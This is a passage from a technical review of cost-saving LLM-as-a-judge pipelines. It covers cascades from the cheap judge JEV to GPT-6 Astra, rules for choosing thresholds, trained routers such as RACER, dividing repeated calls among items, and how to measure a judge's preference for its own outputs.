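JEV judged each pair in both orders, and the pipeline averaged the two probabilities for the same answer. Suppose JEV gives answer A a probability of 0.95 when A comes first and 0.75 when A comes second. The average is 0.85, so the pair goes to the fallback, although the first order alone would have passed the threshold. This precaution rarely matters with JEV. Reversing the order changed its verdict on 95 of 1,850 pairs, and it had been at least 0.9 confident in its original verdict on only 3 of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed 77 verdicts and had been at least 0.9 confident in 40 of them, so a cascade that starts with such a judge has more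 reason to judge each pair in both orders.

The table shows the results on the held-out pairs.

| Held-out pairs | JEV alone | Cascade | GPT-6 Astra alone | Pairs escalated | JEV's errors escalated | Cost relative to GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (1,340) | 92.8% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 24.8% | 82% | 26.7% |
| JudgeBench (270) | 81.3% | 92.2% | 93.0% | 64.8% | 90% | 66.8% |
| All (1,610) | 90.9% | 93.4% | 92.5% | 31.5% | 85% | 41.4% |

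The combined figures mostly reflect RewardBench, which supplied 83% of the pairs. On JudgeBench, the cascade was slightly less accurate than GPT-6 Astra, though the difference was within sampling error, and it saved only a third of the fee.

The evidence for the cascade's 0.9-point lead over GPT-6 Astra is weaker than the evidence for its saving. The lead comes entirely from 1,100 RewardBench pairs that the team added after fixing the threshold, and nobody reread the labels of those pairs. On the 400 RewardBench pairs in the human check, rereading the disputed items widened GPT-6 Astra's advantage over JEV from 1.3 points to 3.0. If the added pairs have similar label errors, some of the cascade's apparent wins are due to those errors. The evidence supports the conclusion that the cascade roughly matches its fallback at well under half the price on this mix of items.

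The cascade works on this mix because few items need the expensive judge. Li and colleagues sorted the public items by how many of the other 13 language-model judges got them wrong. On the 3,286 items that all 13 got right, JEV scored 99.8% and GPT-6 Astra 99.7%. On the 311 that at least ten got wrong, both scored 9.6%, and many of those labels are doubtful. Escalating items from either group therefore adds cost without improving accuracy. Almost all of GPT-6 Astra's advantage came from the 614 items that between three and nine judges got wrong, where it led by 13 to 15 points.

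The team then ran the same policy live on 510 of the held-out pairs to measure response times, which the earlier calculation could not provide. The live run matched that calculation's decision to keep or escalate on 98.6% of pairs. It scored 92.5%, compared with 93.1% for GPT-6 Astra. Its fee was 57% of GPT-6 Astra's because JudgeBench made up more than half of this sample. The median pair took 0.27 seconds, compared with 2.10 for GPT-6 Astra alone. Kept pairs took 0.18 seconds and escalated pairs took 2.50, since an escalated pair waits for both judges. The 95th percentile fell only slightly, from 4.49 seconds to 4.26.

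### Choosing the threshold

A developer chooses the threshold by running both judges on every item in a labelled set. For each candidate threshold, an item scores 1 if the cascade is right and the fallback wrong, −1 if the cascade is wrong and the fallback right, and 0 otherwise. The average score estimates how much accuracy the cascade gains or loses compared with the fallback. The developer then picks the lowest threshold that keeps any loss within a chosen tolerance, which Li and colleagues set at two percentage points, because a lower threshold escalates fewer items.

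The simpler version, the point rule, takes the average at face value and requires it to be at least −0.02. The lower-bound rule allows for the small size of the sample. It requires

mean of *d* − 1.645 × *s*/√*n* ≥ −0.02

where *s* is the standard deviation of *d* and *n* the number of labelled items. The left-hand side is an approximate 95% lower limit on the true average. If no threshold passes, the pipeline escalates everything.

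The two rules gave different results on one of the team's labelled sets, which had 100 pairs from PPE. At a threshold of 0.9, the cascade kept 38 first-stage verdicts. It got two pairs wrong that the fallback, GPT-6 Astra, got right, and it corrected none of the fallback's errors. The average difference was −2 points, which passed the point rule, but the lower limit was −4.3 points, which failed the lower-bound rule. The lower-bound rule instead gave a threshold of 0.95, at which the cascade kept 24 verdicts and lost no pairs. With 100 labels, losing a single pair is enough to fail the lower-bound rule unless the first stage also corrects at least two of the fallback's errors.

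The point rule performed badly in simulation. Li and colleagues repeatedly drew a labelled set from their 1,850 preference pairs, chose a threshold and scored the resulting cascade on the remaining pairs. The table gives the results with 96 labelled pairs.

| Rule | Draws that lost more than 2 points | Median share escalated | Median cost relative to GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point rule, one threshold | 44.0% | 6% | 9% |
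| Lower-bound rule, one threshold | 5.2% | 32% | 42% |
| Point rule, one threshold per benchmark | 11.8% | 12% | 26% |
| Lower-bound rule, one threshold per benchmark | 0.6% | 20% | 34% |

With a single threshold, the point rule failed 40% to 50% of the time at every sample size from 48 to 384, so more labels did not make it reliable. The rule picks the cheapest threshold whose estimated loss is acceptable, so it tends to land close to the two-point limit, where the true loss is about as likely to be above the limit as below it. Separate thresholds for RewardBench and JudgeBench made the lower-bound rule both safer and cheaper, because the strict threshold needed for hard JudgeBench pairs no longer applied to easy RewardBench pairs.

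One of the team's frozen policies failed because of such sharing. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the fallback, the point rule gave a threshold of 0.7. The cascade scored 0.8 points higher than its fallback on the held-out RewardBench pairs but 4.8 points lower on JudgeBench. It had kept 71.5% of JEV's JudgeBench verdicts, and by the accuracy formula JEV must have been 6.7 points less accurate than GPT-5.6 Sol on those pairs. The combined loss was only 0.1 points, so the total alone would have hidden the problem.

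The labelled set was too small and too mixed to reveal the loss in advance. Only 32 of its 96 pairs came from JudgeBench, and a two-point tolerance on 96 pairs allows a net loss of one pair. Two losses on JudgeBench and one gain on RewardBench would therefore have stayed within the tolerance, even though two losses in 32 pairs is a drop of about six points on JudgeBench.

The lower-bound rule understates uncertainty when the labelled set contains no gains or losses. Both *s* and the lower limit are then zero, as if the cascade were certain to match the fallback. But a cascade that loses 3% of items has about a 5% chance of showing no losses in a sample of 100, so a sample of that size with no losses cannot rule out a loss slightly larger than the tolerance. The rule also assumes that future items resemble the labelled ones, and it has no formal guarantee, unlike the cascade by Jung and colleagues.

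Both rules set an acceptable loss of accuracy and then minimise cost. A developer who can estimate the cost of a wrong verdict could instead escalate whenever the expected reduction in errors is worth more than the fallback's fee. In the pooled analysis, GPT-6 Astra was 14.5 points more accurate than JEV on items where JEV's confidence was below 0.6, and about 5.6 points more accurate where it was between 0.6 and 0.9. An escalated verdict cost about a cent, so escalation was worthwhile in the first group if an error cost more than roughly 7 cents, and in the second if it cost more than roughly 20 cents. Above 0.9, escalation did not improve accuracy.

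### The live test on new workloads

The held-out pairs came from benchmarks that Li and colleagues had already studied, so they also tested the whole procedure on two new workloads. They chose tasks where they expected JEV to be weak, to see whether the procedure would escalate enough. One workload was 500 PPE pairs on knowledge, mathematics, science, coding and instruction following. The other was 270 JudgeBench pairs written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whereas the earlier JudgeBench pairs came from GPT-4o. About a third of these 270 pairs reused questions from the earlier sample.

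The team wrote down the protocol before calling either model. They used 100 labelled pairs from each workload to set that workload's threshold by the lower-bound rule, which gave 0.95 for PPE and 0.99 for JudgeBench. They then ran the cascade live on the remaining 570 pairs. Afterwards, GPT-6 Astra judged the pairs that the cascade had not escalated, so that the team could compare the cascade with GPT-6 Astra on every pair.

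| Held-out pairs | JEV alone | Cascade | GPT-6 Astra alone | Pairs escalated | Cost relative to GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE (400) | 78.2% | 88.2% | 88.2% | 67.8% | 69.3% |
| JudgeBench, Claude answers (170) | 70.9% | 94.7% | 94.7% | 89.4% | 91.0% |
| Both (570) | 76.1% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 74.2% | 75.5% |

The cascade matched GPT-6 Astra's accuracy on both workloads, though with this many pairs the true difference could be up to 0.7 points in either direction. It cut the fee by only a quarter, from $16.60 to $12.50 per 1,000 pairs, and the median response time barely changed, at 1.87 seconds against 1.91. A cascade saves little when most first-stage verdicts are uncertain. The earlier threshold of 0.9 would have cut the cost to 62% of GPT-6 Astra's, but lost 0.5 points of accuracy overall and 1.2 points on JudgeBench.

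This result is the best evidence that the procedure protects accuracy on unfamiliar work, because the team fixed every choice in advance. It also shows that savings on one workload are a poor predictor of savings on another. The same two judges cost 27% of the fallback's fee on ordinary preference pairs and 91% on difficult ones.

### Choosing the two evaluators

A cheap judge does not necessarily make a good first stage. After seeing the main results, Li and colleagues tested other cheap judges with the same point rule and the same 96 selection pairs, using GPT-6 Astra as the fallback each time. In the table, "change" is the cascade's accuracy minus GPT-6 Astra's, in percentage points. The cost figures exclude the cost of running Qwen3.5 27B and Skywork on the team's own hardware.

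| First stage | RewardBench: kept | Change | Relative cost | JudgeBench: kept | Change | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEV | 75.2% | +1.3 | 27% | 35.2% | −0.7 | 67% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 47.8% | −0.1 | 62% | 8.1% | −0.7 | 98% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 87.8% | +1.2 | 16% | 63.3% | −7.4 | 39% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.7% | +0.5 | 14% | 79.6% | −4.4 | 31% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 54.8% | +0.3 | 45% | 19.6% | −0.4 | 81% |
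| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B | 76.4% | +2.8 | 22% | 33.7% | −6.7 | 66% |

Skywork and JEV settled almost the same share of JudgeBench pairs without escalating them. On those pairs, JEV trailed GPT-6 Astra by about 2 points and Skywork by about 20, calculated by dividing each loss by the share of pairs kept. Skywork gives no probabilities, so the pipeline used the gap between its two scores as a measure of confidence, but a wide gap was a poor sign of a correct verdict on JudgeBench.

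GPT-4.1 mini shows the opposite problem. Its cascade stayed close to GPT-6 Astra's accuracy only because its low confidence sent 92% of JudgeBench pairs to the fallback, so it could save almost nothing. A first stage saves money only if it settles enough pairs itself to cover its own cost.

These comparisons favour JEV somewhat, because the team made them after the held-out results were known and the three large failures all involved thresholds chosen with just 32 JudgeBench pairs. A stricter rule might have prevented the losses, but with more escalation. JEV may also have competition now, since six open models of the same kind ranked their errors better than JEV did on the pooled public judgments. The team did not test those models in a cascade.

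The choice of fallback can matter as much. GPT-6 Astra was the most expensive judge in the study, but it scored 90.0% on the pooled public judgments, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 91.1% at half the price. A cascade from JEV to GPT-5.6 Sol with a threshold of 0.9 scored 91.2% and cost $1.30 per 1,000 judgments, compared with $2.50 for the cascade to GPT-6 Astra. The team chose that threshold after the results were in, but the comparison still shows that developers should look for a cheaper fallback before attributing the whole saving to the cascade.

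### Escalating when repeated scores vary

When a judge gives only a score, variation in that score across repeated runs can still indicate uncertainty. *An Empirical Investigation of Practical LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques on RewardBench 2* (Lail, 2026) tested this signal on 1,753 questions with four answers each. GPT-5.4 mini scored each answer eight times on a scale of 1 to 10. If the standard deviation of its scores reached a threshold, the average of eight scores from the larger GPT-5.4 replaced the small model's average. A judgment counted as correct only if the best answer had the highest average score, with no ties.

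A single run of GPT-5.4 was right on 71.7% of questions. The average of eight runs of the small model was right on 79.2% at 1.2 times the cost, and the average of eight runs of GPT-5.4 on 81.5% at 5.0 times the cost. Escalation could therefore add only about two points to the small model's average, unless it combined the strengths of both models. Averaging helped partly by breaking ties, which counted as errors. GPT-5.4 had 353 ties with one run and 77 with eight.

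Escalating some of the answers rarely changed which one won. The useful settings were mostly those where the pipeline used either the small model or the large model for nearly everything. Lail attributes this to the task, in which the winner depends on how all four scores compare. The spread of an answer's scores was also a weak signal, since its correlation with a correct judgment was only −0.13.

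A second version used the small model's spread to decide how many times GPT-5.4 should score each answer, from one to eight. It averaged no more than two runs per answer and was right on 74.9% of about 340 held-out questions, at a reported 1.6 times the cost of the single run. Running GPT-5.4 twice on every answer scored 77.3% on the full set. The held-out sample is too small to prove that using the spread lowered accuracy, but there is no sign that it helped.

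The reported cost also appears to leave out the small model's eight runs. Those runs cost 1.5 cents per question, and running GPT-5.4 at least once on each answer adds at least 1.3 cents, so the total is more than twice the cost of the single run. Averaging the eight scores already paid for would have been better than escalating. This result covers only one family of models with reasoning switched off, and the large model cost only about three times as much per token as the small one. With a price gap as wide as the one between JEV and GPT-6 Astra, even a weak signal might save enough to cover its cost.

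### Where confidence stops helping

JEV's confidence is most useful when it is lower on the items JEV gets wrong, which was broadly true of verdicts that a judge has to derive. When a judge can read the verdict directly from the text, as with chat quality, refusals of harmful requests or claims checked against evidence, JEV scored within about two points of GPT-6 Astra, but it trailed by 7 points on expert knowledge, 13 on code, 14 on mathematics and 28 on logic puzzles. Both judges were almost perfect on code pairs with a visible bug, but on competition programming problems, where the judge has to trace what the code does, JEV scored 76% and GPT-6 Astra 98%.

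JEV usually had low confidence in derived verdicts, so the cascade more often wasted money on them than lost accuracy. In the live test, it escalated all 19 competition programming pairs and so cost 1% more than GPT-6 Astra alone. The signal was poorer on PPE pairs that test whether an answer follows formatting instructions, with an AUROC of 0.57. The cascade escalated 86% of those pairs and still finished 1.2 points behind.

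Polished wrong answers are a bigger problem, because JEV can prefer them with high confidence. Li and colleagues tested this on 500 RM-Bench questions, whose answers come in three styles, from concise to elaborately formatted. JEV's accuracy was 85.4% when both answers had the same style and 76.6% when the wrong one was more elaborate, while GPT-6 Astra's fell only from 91.8% to 90.1%. JEV's AUROC also fell, from 0.84 to 0.76, and its error rate among verdicts with confidence of at least 0.9 rose from 3.0% to 7.9%.

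A cascade with a threshold of 0.9 would have scored 1.0 point lower than GPT-6 Astra on pairs where the wrong answer was more elaborate than the right one. Raising the threshold to 0.99 would have closed this gap but escalated 76% of the pairs. A developer would need labelled examples of such pairs to know that the stricter threshold was necessary, because a threshold of 0.9 would have looked safe on pairs with matching styles.

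Whatever the threshold, escalation cannot correct errors that the stronger evaluator also makes. GPT-6 Astra repeated 15 of JEV's 75 errors on JudgeBench. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) found in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* that cascades starting with JEV cut costs but seldom beat the best single judge by much.

Confidence did not indicate accuracy when the judges evaluated free-form answers without a reference. Human annotators had marked half of the 200 chat responses in the sample as containing false information. JEV agreed with the annotators on 53.5% of the responses, GPT-4.1 mini on 54.0% and GPT-5.4 on 56.0%, when guessing would give 50%. Their average confidence was between 0.91 and 0.96. JEV's AUROC was 0.50, so no confidence threshold could pick out its errors. Sending more verdicts to the fallback would have helped little, because even GPT-5.4 was only 2.5 points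 better than JEV. The team did not try GPT-6 Astra on this sample. When the judges could check summaries against a source document, JEV's agreement with the labels rose to 69.8% and its AUROC to 0.69. The texts and the origin of the labels also differed, so the document may not explain the whole improvement.

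## Choosing the evaluator before any verdict is given

A router avoids the first call that a cascade makes on every item, but it has to predict from the item alone which evaluator is needed.

That saving is negligible with a first stage as cheap as JEV, but it grows as the two evaluators get closer in price, as when a single model can judge either with or without reasoning first. Suppose half the items need the expensive evaluator, a cheap verdict costs 1 and an expensive one costs 4. A cascade costs 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3 per item, and a router costs 0.5 + 0.5 × 4 = 2.5, a sixth less.

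### How a router decides

Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev (2024), in *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs*, worked out the best rule for models that answer questions, and it applies equally to judges. For each item *x*, the router picks the model *i* with the highest value of

*q_i*(*x*) − *λ* × *c_i*(*x*)

where *q_i* is the model's estimated quality on the item, *c_i* is its estimated cost, and *λ* is the amount of quality that one unit of cost must buy. Suppose two judges cost 1 and 5 per verdict and *λ* is 0.03. The expensive judge must then be at least 12 points more likely to be right. On a chat pair with estimated accuracies of 94% and 95%, the router picks the cheap judge. On a mathematics pair with estimates of 65% and 90%, it picks the expensive one.

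The rule fails if the estimates are poor. A router needs good estimates before the model runs, and a cascade needs them afterwards. In tests on answering models, a method by Dekoninck and colleagues did better than either design. It could start with any model and choose again after each answer.

A developer can get such estimates for evaluators by running every candidate on labelled items, recording which verdicts were right, and training a small model to predict from the text whether each candidate will be right. Wu and Lu (2025), in *Reward Model Routing in Alignment*, did this for a set of reward models. Their router reads both answers as well as the prompt, because a reward model's verdict also depends on how the answers differ. They warn that a router trained once on a fixed data set may fail on different data, so they kept updating theirs while it was in use.

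### When reasoning helps a judge

The most detailed study of routing between judges is *Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). It used three small open Qwen3 models, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, which can reply with or without reasoning first. Each model judged the pairs in JudgeBench, RewardBench and RewardBench 2 in both modes. Even without reasoning, the judge wrote a short explanation before its verdict.

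Reasoning raised the smallest model's overall accuracy from 70.0% to 78.4%, using about 19 times as many tokens. It raised the middle model's accuracy from 82.0% to 86.5% and the largest model's from 82.2% to 87.9%, each with about 6 times as many tokens. Relative to the tokens used, the gains were largest in mathematics and coding. In safety and knowledge, the gains were small, and accuracy sometimes fell.

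Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, found a similar pattern when they tested two of the same models on RewardBench, presenting each pair of responses in both orders. The last column gives results for the 4B model without reasoning but with a written rubric for the task.

| RewardBench category | 1.7B, no reasoning | 1.7B, reasoning | 4B, no reasoning | 4B, reasoning | 4B, rubric only |
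|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 86.5% | 93.0% | 95.1% | 96.1% | 93.2% |
| Hard chat | 46.6% | 60.1% | 60.1% | 78.8% | 68.9% |
| Safety | 71.6% | 71.7% | 84.2% | 87.7% | 95.3% |
| Mathematics and code | 65.8% | 86.9% | 77.1% | 96.1% | 78.5% |

On safety, the rubric helped the 4B model three times as much as reasoning did. Jayarao and colleagues attribute this to the task, which is to apply a specific policy that a judge can't work out by reasoning longer.

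They also found a much smaller difference in computation, with reasoning requiring 1.3 to 2.9 times as much for these two models. This is probably because their figure includes reading the prompt and both answers, which takes the same amount of computation in either mode, while Zhang and colleagues counted the tokens that the judge generated. A router can save less when reading makes up more of a developer's bill.

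Zhang and colleagues read individual cases and describe three patterns. One is that reasoning helps when the judge has to check something. For example, one JudgeBench question was how many times 7 divides the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 50. The answer is 8, because seven of the numbers are multiples of 7 and one of those, 49, contains a second factor of 7. The judge chose correctly when it reasoned through the calculation, but without reasoning it chose the more detailed answer, which miscounted the contribution of 49.

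Reasoning is redundant when the right choice is plain from the text. For example, both modes rejected an answer that attributed the colour of Mars to copper oxide instead of iron oxide. Reasoning can also cause errors when it brings in irrelevant considerations. On a multiple-choice medical question, the reasoning judge treated the question as mainly about testing a patient's sense of vibration and rejected the correct answer because it chose a different option. The quick mode judged the same pair of answers correctly.

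The team chose these cases as illustrations, so the cases do not show how common each pattern is. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) did count the disagreements for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and found a sizeable group of pairs that the fast mode judged correctly and the slow mode misjudged.

The simplest router would be the judge itself. Zhang and colleagues asked each of three models whether it needed to reason about a pair before judging it. For all three, the answer was yes more than 99% of the time, so this method used about as much compute as reasoning about every pair.

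### Training a router to a budget

Zhang and colleagues instead trained a router, which they call RACER. They ran both modes on about 40,000 labelled pairs and recorded whether each verdict was right and how many tokens it used. The router is a small neural network. It receives a numerical summary of the prompt and the two answers, produced by a separate embedding model, and returns the probability of using the reasoning mode. In its basic form, training solves this problem:

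maximise E[*r*(*z*, *a*)] subject to E[*c*(*z*, *a*)] ≤ *C*

Here *z* is a prompt with its two answers, *a* is the mode the router picks, and E is the average over the training pairs and the router's choices. The reward *r* is 1 if the verdict matches the reference label and 0 otherwise. The cost *c* is measured relative to a verdict without reasoning, and the budget *C* limits the average cost, so *C* = 3 allows an average of three times the cost of never reasoning.

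The router learns to maximise correct verdicts minus *λ* times cost, with the same *λ* as in the routing rule. Training enforces the budget by adjusting *λ*. When the average cost exceeds *C*, *λ* rises, so reasoning must improve accuracy by more for the router to choose it. When the average cost is below *C*, *λ* falls, reaching zero if the budget is generous.

A router trained this way can fail if later items differ from the training pairs. It may reason about the wrong ones, or it may overspend because the new items take longer to reason about. RACER therefore trains for the worst case within a limited range:

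maximise min E_*ρ*[*r*] subject to max E_*ρ*[*c*] ≤ *C*

The minimum and maximum are taken over every reweighting *ρ* of the training pairs within a distance *δ* of the original weights. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ *ρ*(*i*) log(*ρ*(*i*)/*ρ*₀(*i*)), where *ρ*₀(*i*) is the original weight of pair *i*. It is zero when the weights are unchanged and grows as *ρ* moves away from *ρ*₀.

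For accuracy, the worst-case weight of pair *i* is proportional to exp((*r̄* − *r_i*)/*τ*), where *r_i* is the router's expected accuracy on that pair and *r̄* is the average. For cost, it is proportional to exp((*c_i* − *c̄*)/*τ*). Pairs that the router handles badly therefore count for more in the accuracy term, and expensive pairs count for more in the cost term. A smaller *τ* makes these differences larger. If the router has expected accuracies of 0.9 and 0.5 on two pairs, the accuracy weight of the harder pair is 1.5 times that of the easier one when *τ* is 1, and 55 times when *τ* is 0.1.

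Reweighting can only change the proportions of the pairs already in the training set. If that set has no legal questions, no weighting can prepare the router for them. Zhang and colleagues addressed one such gap by drawing half of the training pairs from mathematics and code, because their general data set had too few pairs of those kinds.

### Accuracy against budget on new data

The team tested RACER on the three benchmarks, none of which was a source of training pairs. They compared it, at a budget of 4, with three earlier routers designed for answering models. Each cell gives average accuracy and actual cost.

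| Router | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RouterBench-KNN | 71.3% at 2.6 | 84.1% at 2.5 | 86.8% at 2.6 |
| RouteLLM-MF | 69.4% at 3.8 | 84.7% at 3.4 | 88.2% at 4.1 |
| M-IRT | 71.6% at 3.4 | 84.3% at 2.7 | 88.9% at 3.4 |
| RACER | 72.2% at 3.6 | 85.8% at 3.4 | 90.0% at 3.9 |

RACER was the most accurate with all three judges, but it often cost more than the other methods. The fairest comparison is with RouteLLM-MF on the 4B model, where both cost 3.4 and RACER was 1.1 points more accurate.

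An appendix gives results at several budgets for two 8-billion-parameter judges built on Llama, one that reasons and one that doesn't. It doesn't identify the test pairs. The last two columns show the results of reasoning equally often, but on randomly chosen pairs.

| Budget | RACER accuracy | RACER cost | Random accuracy | Random cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never reason | 67.3% | 1.00 | | |
| 2.0 | 79.4% | 2.05 | 73.0% | 2.44 |
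| 2.5 | 80.4% | 2.45 | 75.0% | 2.88 |
| 3.0 | 80.9% | 2.89 | 76.1% | 3.15 |
| 3.5 | 80.8% | 3.20 | 77.0% | 3.39 |
| Always reason | 79.9% | 4.12 | | |

At a budget of 2.5, RACER was slightly more accurate than reasoning on every pair, at 60% of the cost. This is possible because some verdicts that the quick judge gets right come out wrong with reasoning. RACER was also cheaper than random choice at the same rate of reasoning, so the pairs it selected for reasoning must have needed less of it than average. The cascade from JEV to GPT-6 Astra instead escalated items that cost more than average, since its threshold did not depend on cost.

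These results are better evidence for learned routing than for the protection against changed data. In the benchmark tests, the team switched off the reweighting for cost and set *τ* to 1 for accuracy, so no pair could count more than 2.7 times as much as another. They also left the basic router, which has no reweighting, out of that comparison.

Two smaller experiments did include it, using the 4B model and a budget of 2 on the OffsetBias data set, where reasoning cost 4.7 times as much as a quick verdict. When the training pairs had a higher cost ratio (11.2), every version stayed within budget and reweighting for accuracy gave the best results. When the training pairs had a lower ratio (3.4), reweighting for cost kept spending within budget but made the router less accurate than the basic version. To choose between these protections, a developer therefore has to guess whether future items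 will be cheaper or more expensive to judge than the training pairs.

Two gaps make it hard to say how much a router like RACER would save in practice. The study counts only the judge's tokens, but the embedding model must also read every pair, and its 4 billion parameters make it larger than the smallest judge. The study also doesn't include a cascade that gets a quick verdict first and uses reasoning only when confidence is low. Such a cascade would spend half of a budget of 2 on quick verdicts, but it would have more information about each pair when deciding whether to use reasoning.

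### Deciding how many times to ask

A developer with a single judge can still choose how many times to ask it about each item. Some items need far more repetition than others. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare each of 29 pairs of answers 50 times. The verdict never changed on 8 pairs for one judge and 10 for the other. On another 8 pairs for each judge, more than a fifth of the verdicts went against the majority. On average, it took 11 runs to have a 95% chance of matching the majority verdict of all 50.

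Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026), in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, worked out how to divide a fixed number of calls among items that a judge scores on a scale. They treat each score as the item's true score plus random noise that averages zero. If the noise on item *i* has variance *σ_i*², the average of *n_i* scores has an error variance of *σ_i*²/*n_i*. To make the largest of these error variances as small as possible, calls should be proportional to variance:

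*n_i* = *B* × *σ_i*² / Σ *σ_j*²

where *B* is the total number of calls. Suppose one item has a variance of 4, another has 0.25, and there are 100 calls. The formula gives about 94 calls to the noisy item and 6 to the steady one.

| Calls (noisy, steady) | Error variance, noisy item | Error variance, steady item | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 50 | 0.080 | 0.005 | 0.085 |
| 94, 6 | 0.043 | 0.042 | 0.084 |
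| 80, 20 | 0.050 | 0.013 | 0.063 |

The worst error variance falls by nearly half, from 0.080 to 0.043. An even split would need 188 calls to match that. The sum of the variances hardly changes, because the steady item's variance rises by about as much as the noisy item's falls. A developer who cares about total squared error should divide the calls in proportion to the standard deviation, which gives the 80 and 20 in the last row. That rule follows from a more general result in *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026). Both rules are meant for scoring each item accurately. Estimating one average over all items is a separate problem.

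The variances are unknown at the start, so Saha and colleagues begin with a warm-up in which every item gets the same number of calls. Each further call goes to the item with the highest ratio of estimated variance to calls so far. They deliberately overestimate the variance of items with few calls, so that an item isn't denied further calls just because its first few scores happened to agree.

The method was tested in simulation on 1,000 answers from HelpSteer2, a data set with human ratings for helpfulness and other attributes. Two small judges had rated every answer 30 times on each of four attributes, and the simulation drew from those ratings. With 50,000 calls to GPT-4.1 nano, the method's worst error in helpfulness was 0.265, compared with 0.413 for an even split of the calls. With 100,000 calls, the even split still had a worst error of 0.291.

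Saha and colleagues conclude that their method needs about half as many calls as an even split. This held in four of the eight combinations of judge and attribute. In the other four, the method's worst error with 50,000 calls was 6% to 22% higher than that of an even split with 100,000. The warm-up alone took about 20 calls per answer, so the method doesn't help a pipeline that can make only a few. The team tuned the warm-up's length on the same experiments, and when it was half as long, the advantage had vanished by 50,000 calls.

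When judges differ in price, the choice of judge and the number of calls must be decided together. Lee and colleagues prove that each item's budget should go entirely to the judge with the lowest product of price and variance on that item. Suppose a cheap judge costs 1 per call and has a variance of 4 on some item, while a strong judge costs 10 and has a variance of 0.5. The products are 4 and 5, so the budget should go to the cheap judge. A budget of 100 buys 100 cheap scores, whose average has an error variance of 0.04, or 10 strong scores, whose average has an error variance of 0.05.

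This result depends on the assumption that every judge is right on average. If a judge's scores are off by a constant bias *b*, the expected squared error after *n* calls is

*b*² + *σ*²/*n*

and only the second term shrinks with repetition. If the cheap judge rates the item half a point too high, its expected squared error after 100 calls is 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.29, almost six times the strong judge's 0.05. A million more calls could not bring it below 0.25. When Lee and colleagues tested their method on HelpSteer2, the error levelled off above zero, possibly because the judges' average scores differed from the consensus scores that served as the truth. They point out that without outside information about the bias, the true score cannot be recovered at all.

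Allocating calls by variance can even direct them away from such errors. If a judge gives an item the same wrong score every time, the variance is zero, so the item gets almost no calls after the warm-up. The same happens when a developer sets the judge's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero, because the scores then barely vary, whether they are right or wrong.

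## Self-preference: when a model favours its own outputs

Self-preference is a judge model's tendency to rate its own outputs higher than their quality warrants. Repeated calls to the judge cannot remove this error. Models often judge their own outputs, for example when a developer has a model check its own work or ranks several models with one of them as the judge.

### Merit, bias and error

Suppose a judge compares 100 of its own answers with a rival's and picks its own 70 times, but its answers are better in only 65 cases according to the reference labels. The bias is 5 points, because 15 of the 20 points above an even split come from the judge's answers being better.

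The 5 points are a net figure. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, split the bias into undeserved wins and missed wins:

bias = (1 − *a*) × *u* − *a* × (1 − *m*)

Here *a* is the share of pairs in which the judge's own answer is better, *m* is how often the judge picks its own answer in those pairs, and *u* is how often it does so when its answer is worse. Suppose the judge's answer is better in 65 of 100 pairs. If the judge picks its own answer in 60 of those 65 and in 10 of the other 35, it gains 10 undeserved wins and misses 5 deserved ones.

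Even the 10 undeserved wins may not come from self-preference. The judge may both write and prefer long, heavily formatted answers, in which case it would favour any model with that style. Or it may be unable to identify the correct answer.

Incompetence is the hardest of these to rule out. Suppose a judge cannot solve a problem, writes a wrong answer and later prefers that answer to a correct one. This looks like bias, but the judge might have preferred any wrong answer to that problem. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that harmful self-preference persisted mainly on items where the judge had done badly at the task. A developer can separate incompetence from self-preference by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer and asking again. If the judge picks its own wrong answer in 10 of the 35 pairs and the other model's in 8, incompetence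 explains 8 of the 10 wrong choices, and the other 2 may be self-preference.

### Win rates and reference judgments

Early studies had no reference labels to check the judges against. In one of them, *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 compare their own news summaries with summaries by the other models and by people. Self-preference can still be detected without labels, because the true win rates of two competing models must add up to 100%. If one judge gives itself 70% against the other, and the other gives itself 45%, together they overrate themselves by 15 points. In the study, the total was above 100% for every pair of models, but the total alone cannot show how much each judge contributed to the excess.

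The team suspected that the models favoured summaries they recognised. GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. After training on 500 examples, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 exceeded 90%. The versions that were better at recognising their own summaries also preferred them more strongly. In another test, the team told the judges which model had written each summary, but swapped the names. On one of the two news data sets, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred the summary labelled as their own, even though the other model had written it. The swap made no clear difference on the second data set or with Llama 2.

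To correct for answer quality, *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) takes the win rate a judge gives its own answers and subtracts the win rate a panel of three other models gives the same answers. The result is the DBG score. For example, Qwen2.5 72B gave itself a win rate of 52.3% against Llama 3.1 70B, while the panel gave it 54.5%. Its DBG score was therefore −2.2, meaning that it slightly underrated its own answers. Llama put Qwen's win rate at 50.0%, so comparing only the two models' judgments would have suggested that Qwen favoured itself by 2.3 points.

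The panel is an imperfect reference. On 100 pairs that people also judged, the panel and the people agreed on only 74. The panel gave one model a win rate of 66%, while the people gave it 63%. A DBG score of two or three points could therefore come from the panel's errors.

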